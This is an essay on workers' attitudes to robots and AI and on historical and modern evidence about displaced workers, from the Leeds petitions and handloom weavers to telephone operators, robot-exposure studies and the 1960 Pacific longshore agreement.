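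### Approving of robots and expecting job losses

Europeans tend to like robots at work but also think they destroy jobs. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) is based on interviews with 26,415 people across the European Union in spring 2024. About 62% viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, and 66% agreed that more jobs would disappear than new ones would appear, so at least 28% must hold both views.

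Opinion varied greatly by country. In Denmark, 86% were positive and 45% expected a net loss of jobs, compared with 48% and 80% in Greece. Managers were less likely than the unemployed to agree that robots and AI "steal" people's jobs (57% compared with 72%). The report gives no separate figure for manual workers on these questions.

In *Fear of robots at work*, Dekker, Salomons and van der Waal (2017) used European survey data to show that people with more to lose economically from robots were more afraid of them. Manual workers, for example, were more afraid than managers and professionals. Their fear seems reasonable given their position, and a company is unlikely to remove it by explaining how robots work.

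Among people who knew how their employer used digital technology to manage staff, 79% viewed robots and AI at work positively, compared with 46% of those who did not know. Openness may reassure people. But employers with good news have more reason to share it, and large firms, where opinions are more favorable anyway, are the most likely to inform their staff. Most respondents (77%) thought it important to involve workers and their representatives when employers design and adopt new technology.

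### The MIT survey of nine countries

*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (Armstrong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed recent survey of workers' own views. The polling company Ipsos ran it in January 2024 in Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper reports a sample of more than 9,000, though its country table adds up to 8,868, of whom 4,833 were American. Amazon paid for the survey, but the researchers say they designed it and carried out the work independently.

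Respondents answered more than 200 questions. The central ones asked how new technology and automation affect five aspects of a person's own work: safety and comfort, pay, autonomy, the chance to learn and advance, and job security. Respondents answered these on a five-point scale from negative to positive. The researchers calculated scores by subtracting the percentage of negative answers from the percentage of positive ones. A score of +5 could mean 45% positive and 40% negative, or 10% positive and 5% negative, with everyone else neutral.

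| Country | Safety and comfort | Pay | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | +48 | +17 | +49 |
| Spain | +37 | +13 | +20 |
| Italy | +46 | +18 | +14 |
| Germany | +33 | +10 | +11 |
| France | +29 | +5 | +9 |
| Japan | +34 | +7 | +2 |
| Australia | +32 | +4 | +1 |
| United Kingdom | +29 | +3 | +1 |
| United States | +30 | −1 | −5 |

Workers in every country surveyed expected automation to make work safer and more comfortable. They were much less sure about pay and, outside Poland, about keeping their jobs. Poland's job security score is so far above the others that it would need confirming before anyone relied on it. The American scores are the only negative ones, though they are close to zero.

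About 80% of the sample had office jobs, so a breakdown by type of work is more useful for understanding factories than the headline results. It includes about 1,700 people in physical jobs (operations, production and warehousing). The largest group, 736 people, did a lot of routine work and little complex problem-solving. They scored +32 for safety but −7 for pay and −6 for job security. Another 242 people did a lot of both, and they scored +27 for pay and about +22 for job security.

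Office workers show nearly the same pattern. Those with routine work and few problems to solve scored −6 for pay and −5 for job security. When each group is weighted by its size, the overall job-security scores are close, at roughly +2 for physical jobs and +5 for office jobs. In the statistical models, having a physical job made no significant difference to a worker's attitude once the researchers controlled for tasks and other characteristics.

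This seems inconsistent with Dekker and colleagues' result, but the two can be reconciled. If manual workers are more afraid because more of their work is routine, being a manual worker will explain little in a model that already accounts for routine work. The MIT measure also includes safety and comfort in its average, and hardly anyone is pessimistic about those. For a lights-out factory, the 736 matter most because the owner would automate repetitive work first.

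The workers most positive about automation included those who called themselves champions of new technology, a description that almost implies a positive view. They also included people who like their jobs, solve complex problems, trust others, feel valued by their employer, or already work with robots and AI. Experience may have reassured those already working with the technology, or optimists may have sought out such jobs. Another possible explanation is that workers already displaced by robots were no longer in those workplaces to be surveyed, but Armstrong and colleagues do not pursue it.

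Workers with more education were not more optimistic. In the United States, workers with less schooling were, if anything, more hopeful about job security, though that result depends on how the researchers measure education. Black and Hispanic workers without a degree scored +14 and +15 respectively for job security, while white workers without one scored −8. The researchers had not expected this and offer no clear explanation.

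Together, these characteristics account for only about 17% of the variation in attitudes, so an employer who knew them all would still be poor at guessing how a particular worker felt.

The survey also included an experiment in which everyone read about an imaginary technology called Alpha that their employer was going to give them. A random third learned nothing more. Another third heard that they could give input on how best to use it, and the rest heard that they would earn a bonus if it raised their productivity. All respondents then rated its likely effect on their jobs.

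The bonus raised the average rating from about 3.20 to 3.25 on the five-point scale, a statistically significant but very small increase. It also made people slightly more hopeful about job security, perhaps because a firm that pays bonuses looks healthy. The offer of input had no significant effect. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that one sentence about input may have been too weak to matter, and they are probably right. Reading that your views are welcome is very different from having a union that can stop the line. No one in the experiment received a job guarantee, which is what Hyundai's workers struck for.

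### Losing a job to a robot or to a person

Workers' feelings about being replaced depend partly on whether a robot or another person takes over their job. *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) tested this in scenario experiments and surveys. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019), the research included 11 studies with over 2,000 people in Europe and North America.

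Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* (2019) describes an experiment in which participants read about a firm that needs to cut costs and can replace its employees with new employees or with robots. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to judge the case as outsiders and others to imagine that they were about to lose the job themselves.

*People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers* (Reynolds, 2019) reports that 67% of people considering other workers' job losses preferred that the jobs go to people rather than robots. Only 40% of those who imagined losing their own jobs had the same preference. A later study measured sadness, anger and frustration and found the same reversal.

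Granulo and colleagues argue that people would rather lose their job to a machine than to another person because it threatens their self-worth less. If a new colleague takes your place, the firm seems to have judged that person better than you, whereas people compare themselves less with machines. The effect appeared even when the replacement was a person relying on AI, whose advantage participants could attribute to the software. When people consider someone else's job, their own self-worth is not at stake, so they answer based on other concerns.

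Participants nevertheless saw robots as a greater threat to their economic future than human replacements. A human rival may be better at one job in one firm, but a robot's advantage looks permanent and could make a worker's skills worthless everywhere. A summary quoted by the Rotterdam School of Management calls this "skill obsolescence". According to the Technical University of Munich, the effects also appear among people who recently became unemployed, which makes them harder to dismiss as reactions to an imagined situation.

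This is not evidence that workers don't mind robots, because everyone in the "own job" condition lost the job, and participants were asked only which way of losing it was worse. Factory workers who hear of a new robot are comparing it with keeping their jobs. Fuchs thought it conceivable that employee representatives would react less strongly to automation than to other causes of job loss, such as outsourcing. The response of Hyundai's union gives little support to that idea, although the union's strike was also about profits.

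### Other people's jobs and one's own

Polls also show that people are more likely to expect AI to threaten other people's jobs than their own. In June 2026, 71% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that AI would mean fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *NEW POLL* (2026) found 69% of voters concerned that AI threatens manufacturing jobs. Yet only 12% of respondents to the Pittsburgh survey expected AI to displace their own job, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Americans See Promise in Robotics*.

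These answers can all be sensible. If one job in eight disappeared, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would seven out of eight people who expected to keep theirs. Pew also asked about two decades from now, when many of today's workers will have retired. And people know which awkward parts of their own jobs a robot would get wrong.

But that knowledge can mislead. In *Creative destruction* (2026), people designed games and sold them in competition with games made entirely by AI. The human producers expected to win, but the AI's games outperformed those of both amateurs and professionals. The producers revised their expectations only after seeing the AI at work. Designing games is very different from fitting door panels, but factory workers who don't expect displacement would likewise have little reason to retrain or look for other work in time.

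Armstrong and colleagues doubt that their respondents saw automation as a threat to other people's jobs but not their own. About half said that automation in general leads to more layoffs and less job security, and American workers were roughly neutral about their own security. These answers seemed consistent to the researchers, but the comparison is loose because one question let people tick effects from a list and the other used a scale.

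In their appendix, respondents looked at pictures of specific machines, including humanoids, robot arms and a conveyor belt, and said whether each would displace jobs. On balance, they expected the machines to do so, although the same people were neutral about automation's effect on their own job security. Seeing a specific machine seems to bring job loss to mind more than the word "automation" does.

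### Telling people about the risk

*No Rage Against the Machines* (Zhang, 2019) reports three survey experiments that tested whether reading about automation's present and future effects on jobs would change American workers' policy preferences. Participants became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, immigration and trade did not change. Their support for policies to prepare workers for the disruption did not increase either.

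Golin and Rauh (2022) got a different result in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*. They gave some American respondents information about the probability of losing a job to automation. This increased respondents' support for redistribution and their intention to join a union, but not their inclination to retrain. The results may differ because the probability of job loss feels more personal than news about American jobs in general.

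Neither experiment shows much about what people want from an employer, because taxes and welfare are remote from a plant that is about to cut 200 jobs. The result on unions is the most relevant to factory workers, and it fits what happened at Hyundai and General Motors, where workers turned to their existing unions. The lack of interest in retraining should worry any company that mainly offers displaced workers a course.

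### What interviews add

Interviewers can learn things that no one thought to put in a questionnaire. Armstrong and colleagues describe an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio that named its new robot so that workers would accept it as a "teammate", but the workers did not. Some feared it would take over the core of their work as machine operators. Others found it useless because it often stopped and they could load parts faster by hand. A pollster would have recorded both groups as negative, although a job guarantee would have addressed only the first group's concern.

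Waldman-Brown's *Redeployment or Robocalypse?* (2020) draws on interviews that she and other MIT researchers held in Ohio with 21 owners of small and medium-sized factories, mostly metalworking firms, and with 14 training centres, unions and other institutions. None of the owners had laid anyone off because of automation since 2012. When a machine took over a task, they moved the worker to another task.

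One firm offered classes in computer-controlled machining to everyone who ran its manual machines. Most accepted, one retired, and three kept using the old machines because there was still enough work for them. When the researchers asked a worker in a simple, repetitive job whether a robot could replace him, he said it was "just another thing that'll break".

This is evidence that automation need not lead to layoffs, but the conditions were favourable. Ohio's economy was booming, and owners struggled to find staff at the wages they wanted to pay. The researchers could interview only surviving firms, so they missed workers whose employers had lost out to more automated rivals. Most of the information also came from owners, who have reason to remember redeployments as successful.

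Even these owners expected to need fewer people. Several of the machines they described had reduced hiring. One owner regretted missing the chance to buy a cobot that would have replaced his temporary workers on an assembly line. Another hoped to go from 180 workers to 30 within ten years and then to none. Waldman-Brown thinks lights-out production is out of reach for most such firms because they make small batches of many products on both old and new machines. Their workers may therefore be right to be calm, but we can infer little from this about a purpose-built plant making one product in huge numbers.

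In *Upgrading China through Automation*, Ya-Wen Lei (2022) studied Chinese factories that were automating. She places manufacturers and workers within a government drive to upgrade industry, which makes the state a party to the decision to automate. A poll about robots would miss the state's role and the fact that workers there have no independent union. Without one, a lack of protest is poor evidence that workers agree.

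*The Dual-Edged Sword Effect of Human–Robot Collaboration on Migrant Workers' Well-Being* traces Chinese migrant workers' anxiety about replacement partly to seeing robots do frontline jobs and partly to their limited understanding of the technology. The second explanation understates employers' responsibility, because a worker could understand a robot perfectly and still not know how many jobs the company planned to cut.

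### From an opinion to an announcement

None of these studies followed workers through a real announcement. The MIT experiment comes closest, since participants were told that their employer was about to introduce something new, but Alpha was imaginary and nobody was told that jobs would be lost. Granulo and colleagues presented a job loss, but offered no way to keep the job. The poll questions are mostly about technology in general and don't specify an employer, date or number.

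General warmth towards robots therefore doesn't reliably predict how a workforce will react. A Hyundai assembler could consistently have told Ipsos that automation makes work safer and then voted to strike, because the ballot was about the terms for introducing the robots. The limited evidence suggests that workers would become more opposed once the plan became specific. Pictures of actual machines made people think of displacement, the game designers changed their minds when they saw their competitor's work, and Tesla's employees objected when the company asked them to put on the suits.

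The evidence is less clear on how much a firm promise would soften the reaction. The bonus result suggests that money helps a little, but a small bonus for higher output is a weak test of how a job guarantee would affect someone who expects to be laid off. A better test would survey the same workers before and after an announcement, at some plants where the company guaranteed jobs and others where it offered only reassurance.

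## What happened to workers displaced by earlier automation?

Earlier automation offers some evidence on whether workers' fears about robots are likely to come true. What happened to total employment and wages after a machine arrived is a separate question from what happened to the people whose jobs it took. If a town loses 500 weaving jobs and gains 600 in shops and offices, total employment has risen, but the new jobs may have gone to the weavers' daughters at half the weavers' pay.

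### The Leeds wool workers and the merchants

In 1786 wool workers around Leeds, in northern England, published an appeal in the local newspapers against scribbling machines, which did the first rough combing of wool before spinning. Four men signed the appeal, reproduced in Modern History Sourcebook's *Leeds Woollen Workers Petition, 1786*, on behalf of "thousands".

In 1786, woollen workers in Leeds petitioned against machines that prepared wool for spinning, estimating that the machines had put about 4,000 men out of work. They calculated that one machine did as much in twelve hours as ten men and, because it ran day and night, replaced twenty. Each machine needed four men per shift, or eight in all, which left twelve without work. The petitioners counted 170 machines in the country south-west of Leeds and assumed there were nearly as many in the other directions combined.

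These figures come from people with a strong interest in a high count. They also depend on clothiers processing the same amount of wool as before. If the machines made cloth cheaper and people bought more of it, some of the 4,000 might have found other work in the trade.

The petitioners' main question was how the men were to provide for their families and what trade their children could learn. When people advised them to take up another business, they replied that nobody would support their families while they learned it, and that by the time they finished, "another machine may arise" and take that trade too. An apprenticeship commonly lasted seven years, so a scribbler who began a new one at 35 would have finished at 42.

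Five years later, in *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791*, the Cloth Merchants of Leeds defended machines for dressing cloth, the finishing stage in which workers raised the nap and sheared it smooth. These machines affected a different group of workers, but the merchants cited the scribbling machine as evidence for their case.

The Leeds merchants argued that the town would lose its trade if it held back, because merchants elsewhere in England were already installing the machines and foreign manufacturers paid half as much for manual labour. They also pointed to earlier machines. The scribbling mill, the spinning frame and the fly shuttle had together cut manual labour by nearly a third, and each had alarmed the workers at first, but the merchants wrote that each had helped to raise wages and increase trade.

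The merchants' claim may well have been true of the trade as a whole, but the petitioners had asked about the hand scribblers, and the merchants did not say whose wages had risen. More combed wool meant more work for spinners and weavers, who could earn more even while the scribblers earned nothing.

The merchants made the workers one offer. If the new machines caused a shortage of work "for a Time", contrary to the merchants' expectations, they would give preference to workmen who already lived in the parish and did not oppose the scheme. Sixty-one merchants and firms signed the offer, which specified no wage, number of jobs or length of time. A preference also determines only who gets scarce work, not how much work there is. Because opponents of the scheme were excluded, the offer discouraged workers from petitioning again.

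In February 1817, Lord Lascelles presented a petition to the House of Commons from a large number of cloth-dressers in and around Leeds, who complained that machinery had put many of them out of work. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he had already warned them not to expect relief, given the state of the woollen industry in other countries. The petitioners also asked about the laws they would face if they had to emigrate. At the time, Britain barred skilled artisans from leaving to work in foreign manufacturing.

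Of 3,378 Yorkshire cloth-dressers that same year, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some, leaving fewer than a quarter fully employed, according to figures quoted in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963). Trade was bad everywhere after the Napoleonic Wars, so machinery was not the only cause. But the merchants had treated a shortage of work as an unlikely and temporary setback 26 years earlier.

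### The handloom weavers

Cotton weavers are the best-known casualties of the Industrial Revolution, though machines first made them prosperous. Robert Allen explains the sequence in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018). From the 1780s, spinning factories produced huge quantities of cheap yarn that still had to be woven by hand, so demand for weavers soared, and so did their earnings. Those high earnings made it more profitable to develop a power loom, because each loom would save expensive labour. The merchants' argument therefore held for the weavers for about a generation, until the power loom took over their work.

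The standard estimates, by the statistician George Henry Wood, put a handloom weaver's earnings at roughly 20 shillings a week around 1805, 8 shillings in 1820 and 6 shillings in 1830. Food became cheaper after the Napoleonic Wars, so weavers' purchasing power fell less than their earnings, but it still fell by more than half.

The pay of Britain's handloom cotton weavers fell long before their numbers did. There were about 240,000 of them in both 1820 and 1830, some 43,000 by 1850, and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. Many stayed in the trade for years at wages that barely fed a family. Their looms were at home, often in villages far from a mill, and mill owners preferred to hire women and teenagers to tend power looms. The trade shrank largely through attrition, as older weavers died and fewer children took it up.

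Power looms were probably too few to explain the early fall in hand weavers' wages, although Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes the collapse to their spread between 1800 and 1820. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820. Even if each did the work of three people, together they matched only 42,000 hand weavers, less than a fifth of the total. War had disrupted exports, and plain weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers kept entering the trade and bidding down the price of the work. By 1833 there were about 100,000 power looms, and hand weavers' pay no longer had any chance of recovering.

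The weavers appealed to Parliament repeatedly and got almost nothing. In 1808 the House of Commons rejected a bill to set a minimum wage for cotton weaving. In the mid-1830s a select committee heard much evidence of distress and favoured regulating wages, but the Commons would not pass a law. A royal commission that reported in 1841 also opposed intervention. It advised the weavers to leave the trade and keep their children out of it.

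Workers nationally fared better than this, though not by as much as the growth of industry would suggest. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) points out that cotton became one of Britain's largest industries while its weavers' real wages failed to rise for decades. According to the Stone Center, real wages across the economy also stayed largely flat. Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Average wages grew much faster after 1840, when a weaver who had been 25 in 1805 would have been 60.

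The economist David Ricardo had believed that machinery would benefit workers as well as owners, but in 1821 he conceded that it could harm them. Acemoglu and Johnson think the textile industry was probably why he changed his mind. In their view, automation raises wages only if it also creates new tasks for people or leads to enough hiring in other kinds of work. Hand spinners could turn to weaving in the 1790s, but the hand weavers of the 1830s had few comparable jobs to move to.

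### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

American telephone exchanges are one of the few cases where historical records make it possible to follow both the displaced workers and the next generation. In the early twentieth century, an operator connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, and nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer by the early 1920s. Between 1920 and 1940, it converted exchanges serving more than half of the network to mechanical switching, which let callers dial for themselves.

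Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the timing of these conversions as a natural experiment. The change took minutes in each exchange, and most smaller cities switched all at once, but similar cities switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in March 1939. The researchers used company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages to date the switch in cities across the country. Their main sample has 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

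Feigenbaum and Gross next had to find the operators again ten years later, which is hard with census records because most women changed their names when they married. They traced about 16,000 operators from 1920 to 1930 and 11,000 from 1930 to 1940, using family trees that descendants had compiled on a genealogy website. They compared these operators with working women from the same neighbourhoods who were similar in age, race, birthplace and family situation.

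In cities that had not automated their telephone exchanges, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than the neighbours they were compared with to be working as telephone operators a decade later. Automation reduced this gap by about 8 points, or a third. Former operators in the automated cities were also less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Very few moved to another job in the telephone industry.

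Older women fared worst. Among operators who were 26 or over at the start, those in cities that switched were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later. The effect on younger women's employment was smaller and harder to distinguish from chance. Many younger women would have left work to marry anyway, while older women were more likely to have made a career of the job.

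These are averages over everyone who had once been an operator, including many who would have quit long before the change. A woman who lost a job she meant to keep would have lost much more than the average suggests. A 1933 government report gives survey results for 78 operators in two cities a year after they were displaced. The telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work in other industries, including shops, offices and private switchboards. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group. Many of those who found work had first been unemployed and then earned less than before.

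By contrast, the employment rate of young women who came of age after the change did not fall. The number of young operators dropped by 50% to 80% as soon as a city switched, which removed about 2% of all jobs held by young white American-born women. Because turnover among operators was as high as 40% a year, the loss may have closed off a first job to as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups. More young women instead became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, or worked in restaurants, where pay was lower. There is no sign that young women's wages fell overall, though the wage data for the period are thin.

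Feigenbaum and Gross think other jobs appeared because employers found new uses for a group of capable workers who had suddenly become easier to hire. The telephone system did not create these jobs, since dial phones made little difference to productivity elsewhere. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not employed such workers before. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also found that newspaper advertisements for these occupations increased after a city switched to dial.

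The recovery was weaker in cities that depended heavily on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. In both cases, the loss of operators' jobs outweighed the growth of other jobs. Offices were expanding across the country in these decades, but mill towns had fewer of them. Displaced factory workers today are more likely to live in places like those towns.

### Which modern studies measure automation?

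The 1920 and 1930 censuses did not record earnings, so nobody can say in dollars what the operators lost. Modern tax and insurance records do allow such estimates, but the best-known ones cover the loss of steady jobs for any reason, not just automation. Other studies isolate the effects of robots or automation spending, but some of these track local areas more than individual workers.

| Study | Cause of job loss | Whom or what it follows |
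|---|---|---|
| Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) | Any, at firms that shrank sharply | Long-serving workers in Pennsylvania |
| Davis and von Wachter (2011) | Any, in mass layoffs | Men across the United States |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) | Closures, lack of work, abolished posts | A national sample, interviewed once |
| Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) | Automation of a single job | Operators, and later groups of young women |
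| Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) | Industrial robots | Local labour markets in the United States |
| Dauth and colleagues (2021) | Industrial robots | Local labour markets and individual workers in Germany |
| Bessen and colleagues (2019) | Automation of many kinds | Employees of Dutch firms that automated |

### What losing a job costs

Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan set the pattern for this research with *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993). They used official earnings records for Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986, when its steel mills and other heavy industries were contracting. They studied people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and left firms that had shed 30% or more of their workforce, and compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs.

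A displaced worker's earnings loss should be measured against what colleagues who stayed now earn, not against the worker's old pay. Suppose a worker earned $50,000 and now earns $41,250 in a new job, while colleagues who stayed earn $55,000. The worker's pay has fallen by 17.5%, but the earnings loss is 25%.

Displaced workers in Pennsylvania lost about 25% of their yearly earnings, and the loss was still that large around six years after they left their jobs. Their earnings began to fall before the job ended, probably because struggling firms cut overtime and hours first. Workers who found a new job at a similar firm also lost a lot, and age and sex made only a small difference. The study left out people who had no earnings in Pennsylvania for a whole year, so it missed those who never worked again, and the true average loss may have been larger.

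*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), by Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, uses national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to estimate how much men lost in earnings after mass layoffs at larger firms. The men were 50 or under and had held their jobs for at least three years. Over twenty years, with later losses given less weight, they lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

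A worker who had earned $50,000 loses $70,000 when displaced in good times and $140,000 in bad ones. Employers largely choose when to automate a plant, and doing it during a boom harms the displaced workers far less than doing it during a slump.

It is hard to know whether these losses are a good guide to the losses from automation. They could be too low, because a welder displaced by a robot may find that competitors have bought robots too, whereas a welder whose firm fails can take the same skill to a competitor. They could also be too high, because firms that automate are often healthy and can move people to other work, as the Ohio factory owners did.

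Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that automation usually harms workers less than a mass layoff does. *Automatic Reaction* (2019), by James Bessen, Maarten Goos, Anna Salomons and Wiljan van den Berge, uses a direct measure of what Dutch firms spent on automation services between 2000 and 2016. It identifies years in which a firm's spending jumped far above its usual level, then compares that firm's existing employees with those of firms whose spending jumped years later. Because both groups worked for firms that chose to automate, differences between them are less likely to reflect other qualities of such firms.

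After the jump, existing employees became more likely to leave and worked fewer days. The departures were spread over several years. Over five years, employees lost on average a total of roughly a tenth of one year's earnings. Daily pay barely changed for those in work, so the loss came mainly from time without a job. Older workers lost more, and unemployment and other benefits offset only a small part of the loss.

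The Dutch loss of a tenth of a year's pay over five years is not directly comparable to the Pennsylvania loss of 25% every year. The Pennsylvania average includes only workers who lost their jobs, while the Dutch average includes everyone at the firm, most of whom stayed. If the whole Dutch loss had fallen on one employee in ten, each would have lost a full year's pay. The Dutch data also cover all kinds of automation in nearly all private industries, including office payroll systems as well as robot arms, so they provide little evidence about a plant that goes from 500 people to 20.

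### The latest American count

The newest official figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026). Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed or moved, there was not enough work, or their position or shift was abolished. That is 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. By January 2026, 66.1% of them were working again, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force.

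The number of displaced manufacturing workers rose by about half in a single survey period, from 427,000 to 642,000, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. Makers of durable goods, such as cars and machinery, accounted for most of the increase. Among workers displaced from production, transport and material-moving jobs, 65.3% had found new work. The share was 73.7% in the 2024 survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024).

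Pay after displacement has worsened more clearly than the chance of finding a new job. Distribution Strategy Group reports that about 49% of those who lost a full-time job and found another earned at least as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier. If the same share applied to everyone back at work, only about a third of all displaced workers would have a job that paid at least as much as the old one. These figures understate the loss, because the survey compares new pay with old pay and does not account for the rises received by workers who kept their jobs.

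These survey figures do not measure how many people lost their jobs to machines, because interviewers offer respondents a short list of reasons for job loss that does not include automation. The share of displaced workers whose position or shift was abolished rose from 37.5% in the previous survey to 44%. Automation could explain that increase, but so could mergers or management cuts. An assembler whom GM never recalled to Factory Zero would probably report insufficient work, whether or not a cobot now held the body panels. The survey also leaves out people whom a company avoids hiring by automating, as Amazon plans to do.

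In the 2024 survey, 74.5% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had new jobs, compared with 55.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Among those who had lost manufacturing jobs, 57.4% were working, well below the figure for all industries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that workers who received written notice were about as likely to have a new job as those who did not (67.2% and 64.9%). Notice may still have helped some of them avoid a gap between jobs, but a single interview months or years later would not show this.

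### Robots and total employment in the United States

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo produced the most influential estimate of what industrial robots have done to employment as a whole, in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, between 1990 and 2007. No one had counted the robots in each area, so they calculated how exposed it was from its mix of industries:

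exposure of an area = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry)

If car making employs 20% of an area's workers, and car makers nationally have added 40 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure from cars is 8 robots per thousand workers. An area with no car plants has zero exposure from cars.

American firms might buy robots because their industry is already in trouble, in which case robots could be blamed for job losses that would have happened anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the spread of robots through the same industries in several European countries to predict American exposure to robots. Trouble at an Ohio parts maker cannot explain why French or Italian factories bought robots, though a worldwide change in an industry could still affect factories in both places.

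"Robots and Jobs" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimates that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of American adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The United States added about that many robots between 1990 and 2007, which implies a loss of around 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The loss was larger in areas that received robots, at about six jobs per robot, because laid-off workers spent less in local shops. The national figure is lower because other areas gained a little from cheaper goods.

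The 400,000 jobs were a small part of the American labour market, and more jobs were lost to imports from China in the same years. The method is also more reliable for comparing places than for estimating national totals, which depend on assumptions about trade between areas. But there was no sign in the data that other local jobs made up for those lost to robots, as secretarial work had done for young women after 1920. The research doesn't follow individuals, so it can't be used to distinguish workers who were laid off from school-leavers who never got a job at the plant.

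### Why Germany's results were different

Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner applied much the same method to German data from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Robots reduced manufacturing jobs there too. An earlier version, *German Robots* (2017), estimated the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot, or about 275,000 in all. But growth in service jobs fully offset the loss.

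Dauth and colleagues also used records of individual careers, and found that manufacturing workers in the industries that added the most robots were more likely than others to stay with their original employer. Many took on different tasks in the same plant, often in better jobs. The reduction in jobs came from firms hiring fewer young people, some of whom went to university when they might otherwise have trained for a trade.

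By 2014 Germany had about 7.6 robots per thousand workers and the United States about 1.6, so low exposure to robots cannot explain the contrast between the two countries.

Exports are probably part of the explanation. German makers of cars and machinery export much of what they produce, so a firm that cut its costs with robots could win orders away from foreign rivals and keep its workforce busy. Some of the jobs that German robots eliminated may therefore have been in other countries. American manufacturers sold more of their output at home and were losing sales to imports.

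German and American firms also cut jobs differently. A German company that wants to dismiss people faces stricter laws, a strong union and usually a works council, an elected body of employees that it must consult. Its workers have often completed long apprenticeships, which makes them easier to retrain and expensive to replace. It can therefore be cheapest to move a machinist to programming and hire fewer apprentices. Most American firms can lay people off at short notice, so they have less reason to look for another position for them first.

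This account fits the German career records well, but two countries are too few to prove it. The countries differed in many other ways during those years, including German reunification, a major reform of German unemployment benefits and the growth of Chinese imports. The American data also end in 2007, seven years before the German data.

In the 2017 version of their study, Dauth and colleagues found that medium-skilled machine operators in Germany lost earnings as robots spread, while managers and highly qualified staff gained. Robots raised output per worker but not average wages. A machine operator in a car plant had a good chance of keeping a job with the same employer but could earn less, and teenagers seeking apprenticeships found that some no longer existed.

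## When were displaced workers compensated, and what did they receive?

The merchants of Leeds offered displaced workers priority for whatever work remained. After the Second World War, several American unions got much more for their members, including cash, pensions, medical care and jobs for life. They did best where employers needed the union's consent to bring in new machines. Workers who were outside the union, or too new to be full members, usually got little or nothing.

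### Longshoremen on the Pacific coast, 1960

Until the 1960s, longshoremen loaded most ships by hand, stacking sacks and crates on slings that a winch lifted aboard. On the Pacific coast, their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, had won strict rules for this work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), a sling load of many common goods could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to be unloaded onto the pier and restacked on another pallet before it could go aboard. Each hatch had eight men, four working while four rested.

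Employers could not drop these rules on their own, because the rules were part of the contract and of past arbitration awards. One contract covered the whole coast, so a strike could close every port. The union also had reason to settle, because its leaders believed they could delay mechanization but not prevent it, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. Lim (2015), in *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen*, thinks they settled too soon, because only one company, Matson, was then developing container shipping on a large scale on that coast. But selling the rules early had an advantage, since rules about hand-stacked slings would be worth little once most cargo travelled in steel boxes.

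In October 1960, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change work methods and use labour-saving machines, provided that the work stayed safe and no individual had to work at an onerous pace. In return, the employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that they ran jointly with the union. With $1.5 million from an interim deal in 1959, the total came to $29 million.

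The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) printed an explanation that the two sides had written together. Of each year's payment, $3 million was the men's "share of the machine" and went on retirement, disability and death benefits. The other $2 million was the price of the work rules and backed a wage guarantee. The main terms were:

- No layoffs because of mechanization.
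- Pay for at least 35 hours a week if mechanization reduced the available work. In July 1963 this came to $111.65 a week.
- A payment of $7,920 at 65 for men with 25 years' service, on top of the normal pension, or $220 a month for three years for those who retired at 62.
- Compulsory retirement at 62 if work fell sharply, with $320 a month instead of $220.
- Up to $7,920 for disability and up to $5,000 for the family of a man who died.

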